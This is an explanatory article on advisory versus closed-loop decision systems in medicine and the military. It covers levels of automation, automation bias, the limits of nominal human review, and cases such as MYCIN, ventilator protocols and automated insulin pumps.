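# Advisory and closed-loop decision systems in medicine and the military, and the weakening of human review

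## What is the difference between an advisory and a closed-loop system?

An advisory system produces a recommendation that has no effect until a person acts on it. A closed-loop system measures, decides and acts, then measures the result and adjusts, all without a person approving each action. In medicine, software that warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is advisory. An implanted cardiac pacemaker is closed-loop because it senses the heart's rhythm and stimulates the heart when the rhythm goes wrong. Military systems range from programs that rank possible targets for an officer to air-defence weapons with modes in which they fire at an incoming missile on their own.

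The person in an advisory system is a safeguard, since someone who can refuse a recommendation can in principle catch a bad one. That safeguard can weaken even when the design stays the same. A doctor who approves a recommendation every few seconds can still refuse one, but she has little chance of finding out when she should. Sometimes an institution changes the design and lets the machine act without the approval it used to need. Psychologists and engineers studied both problems in aircraft cockpits and remote-controlled machinery long before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

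### One dose of insulin, three designs

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes have to take it. Too little leaves their glucose high, which does damage over time, and too much can make them unconscious within the hour. Suppose a woman's target is 6 millimoles per litre and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 2. If she measures 10, the correcting dose is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 units. Machines that do this calculation for her can leave her with very different amounts of control.

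An advisory insulin calculator shows "2 units" on a screen. The patient may take two, take one because she is about to go running, or take none. A pump with a veto shows the same dose and starts a two-minute countdown, then delivers the insulin unless she presses cancel. A fully automatic closed-loop pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, delivers the dose it calculates, and uses the next reading to adjust the next dose.

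The designs produce different results when the patient does nothing. If the sensor develops a fault at three in the morning and reads 10 while her true glucose is 6, both pumps deliver two units and bring her down towards 2, which is dangerously low. The calculator does no harm, because nobody is awake to consult it. If her glucose really is 10, both pumps correct it, but with the calculator it stays high until breakfast. Choosing between the designs is therefore partly a choice about what should happen when she doesn't respond, and the better answer depends on how often the sensor fails and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

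Software like the calculator is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who must decide. In *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Greenes (2014) treated advising a person as the central characteristic of clinical systems and named only limited exceptions in which a medical device closed the loop. The main one was the pacemaker, and the others were a few ventilator functions, such as holding airway pressure steady when gas leaks. Clinicians at that time still adjusted insulin pump settings themselves, but pumps that adjust the dose automatically have since come into use.

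A weapon can follow the same pattern. Radar software classifies an approaching object as a hostile missile and recommends that the crew engage it, but nothing launches until the operator gives the order. With a veto, the interceptor launches after fifteen seconds unless the operator stops it. In an automatic engagement, the system launches, tracks whether the object is still flying, and launches again if it is. Delay is more dangerous here than with insulin. An hour of high glucose is usually tolerable, so an insulin system that does nothing without approval is fairly safe. With a missile, waiting a minute may kill a ship's crew, while launching too soon may bring down an airliner, so neither launching nor holding fire is a safe default when the operator doesn't respond.

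### Who has to say what, and when

Engineers call it management by consent when a system acts only after a person approves, and management by exception when it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. A second set of terms describes the person's role: a human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop supervises and can stop actions, and a human out of the loop has no part in individual actions. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a one-page graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), applies these three roles to clinical AI and orders them from most to least human oversight.

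These labels describe how a system is designed, which can differ from how it is used. The woman with the veto pump is on the loop by design, but she is out of the loop while she sleeps because she can't use her veto.

A finer scale came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a distant operator could divide the work of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was then programming an arm to remove a nut from a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, took a new grip and turned again. This was a closed loop supervised by an operator, who could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing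 a stop button.

To counter the common idea that a machine either was automated or was not, Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and by level 4 it proposes a single course of action that the human may take or leave. Authority passes from person to machine in the next three steps:

- At level 5 the computer carries out its proposal if the human approves.
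- At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the proposal before the computer carries it out.
- At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human.

From level 8 up, the human learns less and less about what the computer has done, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the human.

The step from 5 to 6 separates consent from exception, and an advisory system from a closed-loop one. The change is easy to overlook on a screen. Both systems show the operator a proposed action and a button, and the only visible difference may be that the button is labelled "cancel" instead of "confirm".

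Later writers found a single ten-point scale too crude because it ranks systems by who has the last word and captures little of how the person and the machine work together. Some arrangements have no obvious place on it, such as the hospital ordering software Greenes described, which lets the doctor choose the drug but blocks a dose outside safe limits. In a milder version, the doctor can override the warning but has to enter a justification. (A person overrides a system by rejecting or changing what it recommends or does.) Shneiderman (2020) objected to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed treating them as two separate dimensions and aiming for a high level of both. If the wearer of the automatic pump, for example, can set a ceiling on the dose, raise her target before exercise and suspend delivery with one press, she has far more control than the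 wearer of a sealed pump that runs the same program.

### Four stages before anything happens

The ten levels mostly describe the final stages of a decision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the whole process into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level of automation for each stage rather than a single overall level.

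For example, a targeting program might begin with gathering, where it selects which camera and radio feeds to store. In the analysis stage, it matches the signals against patterns and computes the probability that a given vehicle belongs to the enemy. In the choosing stage, it ranks the vehicles and puts one at the top of a list. An officer then approves or refuses the strike. The program is advisory by the definition at the start of this section, because no strike happens without the officer's approval, but the first three stages run without anyone. The officer never sees the vehicles that the program ranked low or the feeds that it did not store, and most of what he knows about the vehicle on his screen comes from the program.

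*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes this as a general tendency in military AI. It argues that the systems filter, rank and frame the data before the human sees it, and that the pace of operations leaves less time to think, so the human keeps the authority to decide but the presentation has already settled part of the decision. The essay offers no measurements and does not establish how often this happens, but the mechanism follows from the four stages.

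Reviewers are useful largely for what they know independently of the machine. Greenes gave two reasons why physicians should check a computer's recommendation: they have findings about the patient that nobody entered into the computer or that it cannot interpret as well, and they weigh considerations that its model leaves out. A physician at the bedside has both advantages, but one who sees the case only as a summary from the same software has lost most of the first.

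An advisory system can also comment on a plan the physician has already written, as did the "critiquing systems" for high blood pressure and anaesthesia that Greenes traced to the early 1980s. With these systems, the physician had to gather and analyse information and choose a treatment before seeing the advice.

### Too much reliance, and too little

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission and omission. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a calculator shows 20 units because of a typing mistake and the patient injects 20. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a patient ignores her shaking hands because the sensor alarm is quiet. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, looked for both errors in pilots of aircraft with computerised displays.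 It described the underlying habit as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot takes a mental short cut by looking at the computer's answer where he would once have looked at the instruments.

Decision support both helped and harmed prescribing in an experiment with medical students. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients, sometimes with correct alerts, sometimes with incorrect ones and sometimes with none. In the simplest scenarios, compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced omission errors, in which students missed a prescribing error, by 38.3%, and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. The students also accepted false alarms, with commission errors at 65.8% in the simplest scenarios and 51.7%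 in the most complex.

Students may be easier to mislead than experienced staff, but experience offers limited protection. Automation complacency occurs when an operator with several tasks at once stops watching the automated one properly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found it in beginners and experts alike, and found that simple practice did not remove it. The stakes in security work are as high as in medicine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

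People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgement. For example, the woman with the veto pump might cancel a week of correct doses because one bad dose once made her ill. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the older terms "misuse" (relying too much on automation) and "disuse" (relying on it too little) to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley.

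Both errors can occur on one hospital ward. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient she finds stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex, a condition known as alert fatigue. A novice colleague delays reporting a patient's slow decline because the system has flagged nothing, which is an omission error. The first nurse may not be showing aversion, since her low opinion of the alerts is accurate if nearly all of them are false, but her reflex will also dismiss a true one. Telling staff to trust the system less would help only the novice.

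### When a reviewer makes things worse

Formal authority is the right to reject what a machine proposes. Effective review also requires someone who has the time, information and skill to recognize wrong output, the authority to reject it, and who does reject it. Nominal review exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome, even when the output is wrong. The same distinction underlies the AMIA graphic's warning that a human "check" is not enough.

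Two reviewers with the same authority can have opposite effects on the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. With no reviewer, all 50 errors go through. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong recommendations, which leaves 10. She also mistakenly rejects 2% of the 950 good ones, which adds 19, for a total of 29 errors. A tired reviewer makes the same 19 mistaken rejections but catches only 20% of the wrong recommendations, which leaves 40. His total is 59 errors, nine more than with no reviewer.

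Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more wrong recommendations than he rejects good ones. Here he has to catch more than 19 of the 50 wrong ones, or 38%. That percentage rises as the machine improves. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 2% of the good ones adds about 20 errors, so review increases the total even if he catches all 10 wrong ones.

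The example assumes that catching a wrong recommendation always leads to the right action, and that every mistaken rejection ends in an error. In practice, a doctor who rejects good advice may still choose something acceptable. The example also counts all errors as equal. If approving a wrong recommendation does more than 1.9 times the harm of rejecting a good one, the tired reviewer is worth having, because he prevents 10 of the more serious errors while causing 19 of the less serious ones. The ratio could be far higher for a strike on the wrong building.

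The least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer catches a fixed share of errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its reviewer less vigilant. Suppose engineers halve the wrong recommendations to 25, but the careful reviewer relaxes and catches 40% of them instead of 80%. She lets 15 through and rejects 19.5 good ones on average, for a total of 34.5 errors, compared with 29 before the improvement.

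The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer approves, is a poor guide to which kind of reviewer an institution has, though institutions often use it because the software records it automatically. The table applies it to the original 1,000 recommendations and adds two reviewers who each reject exactly 50, one without mistakes and the other at random.

| Reviewer | Acceptance rate | Wrong ones accepted | Good ones rejected | Total errors |
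|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 80% | 94.1% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Catches 20% | 97.1% | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Never mistaken | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

The acceptance rates of the careful reviewer and the tired one differ by three percentage points, which a slightly different mix of cases could produce by itself. The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same rate. A high acceptance rate is to be expected both from good review of a good system and from no review at all, and a low one may come from a nurse clicking alerts away. To tell these apart, someone has to determine, independently of the reviewer's responses, which recommendations were wrong.

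## Why do designers leave the decision to a person?

Designers of medical and military systems have given four main reasons for leaving the final decision to a person. The person can catch the machine's errors, knows things the machine does not, and can take responsibility for the result. The person may also have a right to a say, because the decision affects them or because making it is part of their profession. Researchers can test the first two reasons by comparing results with and without the person. The other two are moral and legal, so making the machine more accurate would not refute them.

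The assurance that computers would not replace doctors is about as old as the attempt to automate diagnosis. According to *Digital Futures Past* (2019), a history of data in medicine, many people were deeply unsettled by the idea of a diagnostic process that no human mind could follow. The engineer Vladimir Zworykin blamed critics' objections on the "misconception" that he and his colleagues were trying to replace the doctor.

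### MYCIN and its explanations

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for bacterial blood infections and for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat these diseases before a laboratory has identified the organism. The doctor sat at a terminal and answered questions, mostly in a word or two, and the program applied if-then rules from infectious disease specialists. It worked backwards from possible conclusions. To check whether a patient might have tuberculous meningitis, for example, it searched for rules that pointed to that disease and asked for the facts required to apply them, such as how long the patient had had headaches.

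In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. They gave the same written case summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment each patient actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

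| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN led the best of them by two ratings, and ten cases are too few to establish a ranking, but on these cases it performed about as well as specialists. The study tested only the choice of treatment, because people had already examined the patients and summarized their records. Although the developers meant doctors to use MYCIN, the study compared it with doctors and did not measure whether a doctor would prescribe better with its advice or notice when the advice was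 wrong.

The developers argued for leaving the decision to the doctor because she was responsible for it, whether or not she was the better prescriber. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account of the project, they wrote that physicians "have a moral and legal responsibility for the consequences of their actions". A physician therefore had to understand why a recommendation was appropriate, and the program had to be able to explain it.

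The explanations began as a tool for programmers. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a command that displayed the rule in use, to help him find faults in the program. The team then wrote a routine to translate the rules into English. A doctor could type WHY in reply to a question to see the rule behind it, and type WHY again to follow the reasoning up to its final goal. Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued in 1973 that experts needed to see the steps and facts in a program's deduction so that they could correct them.

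Gorry's argument is about catching errors. The MYCIN team's list of purposes also included acceptance and persuasion, which can work against catching errors, because an explanation that persuades a doctor to follow good advice may also persuade her to follow bad advice. The 200 physicians the team surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program, but the survey did not measure whether explanations made them better reviewers.

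*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly practical reasons why MYCIN never entered routine patient care. Physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and retype laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour when the machine was busy. The team had also lost two infectious disease experts and wanted to work on other problems. It stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made MYCIN's knowledge out of date.

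ONCOCIN, the team's next program, planned chemotherapy and went into limited use at a Stanford cancer clinic in 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen that looked like the paper form they had used before. They could then accept or change the resulting treatment plan.

### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that few doctors had adopted early diagnostic programs partly because the designers had given the computer too ambitious a role. In the Greek Oracle model, the doctor supplies the facts of the case, waits, and receives an answer. She can reject the answer but has no part in working it out.

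Miller and Masarie were criticising their own project. Miller had worked since his student days on INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Miller (2010) recalled in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a single case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time. The doctor had to translate her findings into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 terms, type them in and wait while it slowly worked through the case. Yet Miller wrote that few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities when they met a difficult case. They were stuck on some part of it, and a full consultation was a cumbersome way to help.

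The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), offered the same medical knowledge through a set of tools that answered narrower questions within seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter a few findings that worried her. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. She could also enter her own diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and what to check next. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes this as a shift to a more interactive approach under the user's control. The doctor made the final decision under both designs, but with QMR she also chose the question and did much of the analysis.

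Miller's history also points out that doctors know the order in which a patient's symptoms appeared, but INTERNIST-1 could not record it. In acute appendicitis, pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had lower-right pain and fever for a long time before the pain around the navel begins. In INTERNIST-1, the two patients' records would have differed only in listing "acute" abdominal pain for one and "chronic" for the other. Miller saw diagnosis as piecing together part of a patient's life story over time, so he thought computers should assist clinicians and not replace them.

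Some doctors now use language models much as QMR's designers intended doctors to use QMR. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, several trainees said they formed their own ideas about a diagnosis first and then consulted the model for possibilities they had missed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". That is the trainee's own account, and people who rely too heavily on a machine may not realise they are doing so.

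### An exemption for software that a doctor can overrule

In 1989, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, drafted a policy that exempted software from active regulation if a competent person could step in before the output affected a patient's health. If a doctor was going to check each recommendation, the agency had less need to check the program. The FDA never finalized the draft and later withdrew it, and other rules now apply.

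This gave manufacturers a reason to describe their products as advisory. A program that calculates drug doses is a closed-loop device if it controls a pump directly, and *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes the approval process for such devices as arduous. If the program instead displayed the dose and waited for a nurse to press "confirm", it could have qualified for the exemption, although it would make the same mistakes. The exemption in the draft depended on whether somebody could intervene, so nominal review might have been enough.

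An advisory label might also help a manufacturer in court, since the company could point to the doctor who made the final decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that the question of who would be at fault came up early, along with worries about physicians' autonomy. None of this proves that companies chose advisory designs to escape regulation or blame. The MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 teams were university researchers, and their reasons make sense without such a motive. But a manufacturer could benefit from the label even if the doctor's review did no good.

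In 1997 Randolph Miller and Reed Gardner, writing for a group of health informatics organisations, proposed a finer scheme that graded clinical software by the risk to the patient and the user's opportunity to override it. General reference software, such as an electronic textbook, would need no regulation. Committees in the hospitals that used it would oversee software that gave low-risk advice about a particular patient. Manufacturers of software that gave more complex advice would have to register it and monitor it after sale. Only high-risk software that left the user little or no chance to override it would need the FDA's approval before sale. The scheme improved on the 1989 draft by taking account of how much harm an error could do. Like the draft, it counted the opportunity to override as protection, whether or not users reviewed the software's output effectively.

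### Someone to answer for the use of force

Military officials and lawyers want a person to judge the context of an attack, apply the law, answer for the result and stop a malfunctioning weapon.

A sensor may correctly detect a man with a rifle but miss that he is trying to surrender, which a soldier can see. The law of war also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. To weigh the two, a commander has to judge what destroying a particular bridge is worth on a particular day, which depends on the rest of the campaign. Malfunctions are a worry partly because a single software fault could make every copy of a weapon mistake the same kind of bus for a troop carrier. An operator who has to approve each attack might stop the attacks after the first. One aim of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is to reduce unintended attacks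 of this kind.

Responsibility is the reason that public statements emphasize most. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College, who quote the speech in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, take it to mean that a human stays in the loop for lethal decisions. Her statement doesn't require that, because a captain who switches an air-defence system to automatic can be responsible for everything it then shoots down, even though nobody approves the individual launches.

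Hill and Gerras summarize the military case for keeping humans in the decision as follows. Humans and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so together they have more abilities than either alone and will therefore perform better. Hill and Gerras reject this conclusion for high-intensity warfare because combining the two creates new problems. A person who cannot keep up delays every decision that depends on hers, and a recommendation may be out of date by the time she approves it. To clear the backlog, she may approve recommendations in batches, accept them without scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, a small improvisation like this can lead to a large accident, so the operator who was supposed to guard against unforeseen failure may cause one. This is a prediction, which they support with a few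 reports from users of one targeting system, and they accept that humans with AI will probably work well in some slower kinds of operation.

### Does the person improve the result?

To find out whether a person and a machine do better together, a researcher has to compare the pair with each of them alone. Many medical studies don't test the machine alone. Sutton and colleagues describe a randomised trial of DXplain, a program that suggests diagnoses, in which 87 doctors training in family medicine took a diagnostic test. Those who used the program scored 84%, and the others scored 74%. The comparison shows that the program helped the doctors, but not whether they did better with it than the program would have done alone.

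In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues reached a similar result in 2000 from 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. People often did equally well, but they did substantially better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

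Unlike most people in these comparisons, the reviewer of an advisory system sees the formula's answer before she decides. The results still cast some doubt on the claim that she catches errors. If she overrules the formula every time she disagrees with it, the decisions are only as accurate as her own judgement would have been, so to do better than the formula she has to know when to defer to it.

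Defenders of human judgement reply that a person may know a rare fact that the formula leaves out. In the standard example, which comes from Meehl himself, a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. It is usually right about him, but he broke his leg this morning, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl accepted this but warned that people think they have found such exceptions when they haven't.

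An example shows why that warning matters. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. In 10 of the other cases, the reviewer knows a decisive fact and corrects the prediction, which raises the total to 810. She also reverses 60 predictions because of details that seem important but make no difference. If the formula was right about 80% of those, she makes 48 correct predictions wrong and corrects 12 wrong ones, so the total falls to 774. With 10 real exceptions, she does more harm than good if she reverses more than 16 predictions because of irrelevant details.

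The knowledge claim therefore holds up better than the error claim, but only for facts that change the answer. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that in the few studies where clinicians outperformed the formula, they did so partly by chance and partly because they had more information. That advantage can shrink, because designers can add the order of symptoms to a program like INTERNIST-1, and a language model can take account of a broken leg if somebody mentions it. Sutton and colleagues note that some newer systems use data that humans cannot obtain or interpret, which gives the advantage to the machine.

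Specialists can also disagree about what counts as an error. In one of the MYCIN cases, the program recommended penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight outside specialists had chosen the same treatment. The other four wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If one of the eight had been reviewing the program's advice, whether they found an error would have depended on which specialist it was.

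Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes the same difficulty in diagnosing a blood cancer, where experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. If a program gives a 52% probability that a cell is a type that indicates cancer, Gitau would have it withhold a verdict and pass the cell to an expert. This directs the expert's attention to the cases where the program is least certain. It doesn't catch mistakes the program makes with high confidence, and two experts may still disagree about a borderline cell.

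### What accuracy does not settle

Gitau also argues that the clinical expert should keep both authority over the decision and accountability for it. This could be right even if the expert never improved a diagnosis. When a patient dies after a wrong dose, the family can demand an explanation from the doctor, and a court or medical board can penalise her, but no one can hold a program accountable. However, it is fair to hold the doctor responsible only if she could have acted differently, and her signature on a form does not prove that she had that chance.

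Doctors have long complained that computerised guidelines amount to "cookbook medicine". Greenes records this phrase along with the view that the physician has a prerogative to make the decision. The complaint is partly about accuracy, since a guideline may not fit an unusual patient, and studies can check that. The prerogative is a matter of professional standing, which is a weak reason to give a patient who would have received better treatment under the guideline.

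In war, opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine should never decide to kill because it cannot understand what taking a life means. Hill and Gerras doubt that adding a person guarantees humane treatment. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers rated job applicants as more robotic and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when they believed that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. Hiring is very different from targeting, but the finding suggests that a machine's involvement can change how a person sees the people she is judging. Hill and Gerras also suggest that a system designed to limit risk to humans might make more compassionate choices than a commander with an AI adviser. Someone who thinks that only a human may decide to kill could accept that prediction and still object to the system.

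Patients have the strongest claim to a say, because the decision is about their own bodies. A woman who takes one unit of insulin when her calculator shows two may be making a mistake about her glucose, but she is entitled to make it even if the calculator is better than she is at working out the dose.

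## Where has medicine closed the loop, and with what results?

Automatic insulin pumps and some hospital ventilators now adjust treatment without human approval. A sedation machine designed to do something similar reached the US market but left it within two years. An earlier program for setting ventilators remained advisory. It gave instructions to intensive care staff, and its designers recorded which ones staff refused and how often.

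### Ventilator instructions that staff could refuse

In 1987, doctors at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City started a trial of a new treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a lung failure that leaves the blood short of oxygen. They expected patients treated with the new equipment to get extra attention, which would have made the comparison unfair. To keep the rest of the care equal, a team of 14 doctors and nurses wrote detailed rules for managing oxygen, first as about 25 pages of flow diagrams and then as a computer program.

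Each new blood-oxygen reading triggered the program, which displayed an instruction on a bedside terminal, such as to raise the oxygen in the patient's air supply from 50% to 60%. Staff could refuse an instruction if the rules didn't cover the patient's problem, if the patient was unstable, or if they had a medical reason to disagree. When a doctor challenged the program's logic, the whole team discussed and settled the objection.

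Henderson, Crapo and colleagues (1992), in *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation*, reviewed all 21,347 instructions the program gave for 80 patients. Staff followed 89.7% of them overall. They followed about 64% for the first eight patients, when the software still had many faults, and 92.3% for the other 72. The share of correct instructions rose from 71.5% to 92.8%. An instruction counted as correct if it matched the paper diagrams, so an incorrect one was not necessarily bad for the patient.

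Staff followed 92% of the instructions, but they were selective rather than blindly obedient. In a subset of 12 patients, they followed 97.5% of the correct instructions and only 27.3% of the incorrect ones. If those percentages held for all 72 later patients, 928 of every 1,000 instructions would be correct and 72 incorrect. Staff would refuse 23 of the correct instructions and 52 of the incorrect ones. They would follow the other 925, which is very close to the rate that Henderson and colleagues observed. Refusing 75 instructions at random would have stopped only about 5 of the incorrect ones.

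The staff were good at this partly because they had learned to predict roughly what the program's next instruction would be. A strange instruction made them suspect the data, and they would then go back to the patient's record, correct the entry and run the program again.

The causes of the errors also show why it made sense to keep the loop open, since a direct connection to the ventilator would have carried out many of the incorrect instructions. For the later patients, 58% of these instructions came from data that was late, missing, wrong or unrepresentative. A nurse with an urgent problem might change the ventilator and record the change later, and until then the program would calculate from the old setting. Turning a patient in bed could briefly lower the blood oxygen, and the program would respond as if the patient had got worse. If a therapist typed 5 for a pressure setting that was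 really 25, every instruction was suspect until someone corrected the entry. The rules also included the question "Is paralysis needed?", which the team had not managed to define precisely enough for a computer to answer.

East, Heermann and colleagues (1999) later tested the approach in a randomised trial of 200 ARDS patients at ten US medical centres. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* reports no significant difference in survival or time in intensive care, but patients in the protocol group had less organ dysfunction and less lung injury from overstretching. Staff followed 94% of 38,546 instructions. The protocols ran for 32,055 hours, so an instruction arrived about every 50 minutes on average, which left staff time to think about it.

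Intermountain Healthcare, the group that includes LDS Hospital, kept later versions advisory. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes ventilator protocols in 17 of its intensive care units, where a clinician, usually a respiratory therapist, decides whether to make each proposed change. Such systems can improve results. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports a trial in which software that recommended ventilator changes shortened the time children with lung failure spent on ventilation.

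### Insulin pumps that choose the dose

In an automated insulin system, a control algorithm on the pump or a phone calculates a dose from each reading of a glucose sensor under the skin. The algorithm commonly uses proportional-integral-derivative control or model-predictive control.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control starts from the pump's normal rate and adds three corrections. They depend on how far glucose is from the target, how far and how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing:

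rate = normal rate + P × (distance from target) + I × (accumulated distance) + D × (speed of change)

The woman in the earlier insulin example has a target of 6 millimoles per litre and, in this illustration, normally receives 1 unit an hour. Her glucose is 10 and rising by 2 an hour, and it has averaged 3 above target for two hours. With invented settings of P = 0.2, I = 0.05 and D = 0.3, the corrections are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the current gap, 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 for the accumulated gap and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the rise. Adding these to her normal rate gives 2.7 units an hour, so the pump delivers 0.225 units over the next five minutes. If her glucose were 10 but falling by 2 an hour, the third correction would be −0.6 and the rate would drop to 1.5 units an hour.

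Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient's body to forecast her glucose over the next few hours under different doses. The algorithm selects the series of doses with the best forecast, delivers only the first, and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. Suppose her glucose is 10, her target is 6, one unit lowers her glucose by 2, and 1.5 units from earlier doses have yet to take effect. Those will bring her down to 7, so she needs only half a unit more. The simple calculator in the earlier example, which ignored previous doses, would recommend 2 units and send her towards a dangerously low 3.

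Meals are difficult for both methods. Insulin infused under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, while glucose from food can enter the blood within minutes, so insulin delivered after the sensor detects the rise acts too late. If the pump then delivers a large dose, some of that insulin will still be working after the glucose from the meal has gone. Faster insulin might help. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (Thabit, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two insulins in a closed loop with simulated missed meal doses.

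Most commercial systems are hybrid, according to the 2026 review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. The algorithm adjusts the background insulin, but the user has to announce each meal and enter its carbohydrate so that the pump can deliver insulin in time. Unlike the staff at LDS Hospital, she supplies a measurement that the sensor can't make early enough, and nobody checks it. People often misjudge the carbohydrate or leave it out, according to the review. If one unit covers 10 grams and she enters 40 grams for a 60-gram meal, she receives 4 units instead of 6. Without a later correction by the algorithm, her glucose would end up 4 millimoles per litre too high.

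A fully closed loop needs no meal announcements, so it avoids these errors but has to react late. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article, describes a test of this trade-off in 16 adolescents at a residential camp. Each spent three days entering carbohydrate amounts, three days announcing meals without an exact amount, and three days announcing nothing, in random order. Average time in range, the share of the day with glucose at an acceptable level, was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. The study was too small to detect a modest difference, and glucose may be easier for an algorithm to control during three days at a camp than over months of ordinary life.

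Results in a sicker group were lower but still favoured the closed loop. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, another 2026 review, reports a trial in which 26 adults on kidney dialysis spent 20 days with a fully closed loop and 20 days on conventional insulin treatment. Their time in range was 52.8% with the loop and 37.7% without it, a difference of more than three and a half hours a day. They spent very little time with low glucose under either treatment. However, during conventional treatment they wore a sensor whose readings they couldn't see, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of automatic dosing from the benefit of seeing the readings.

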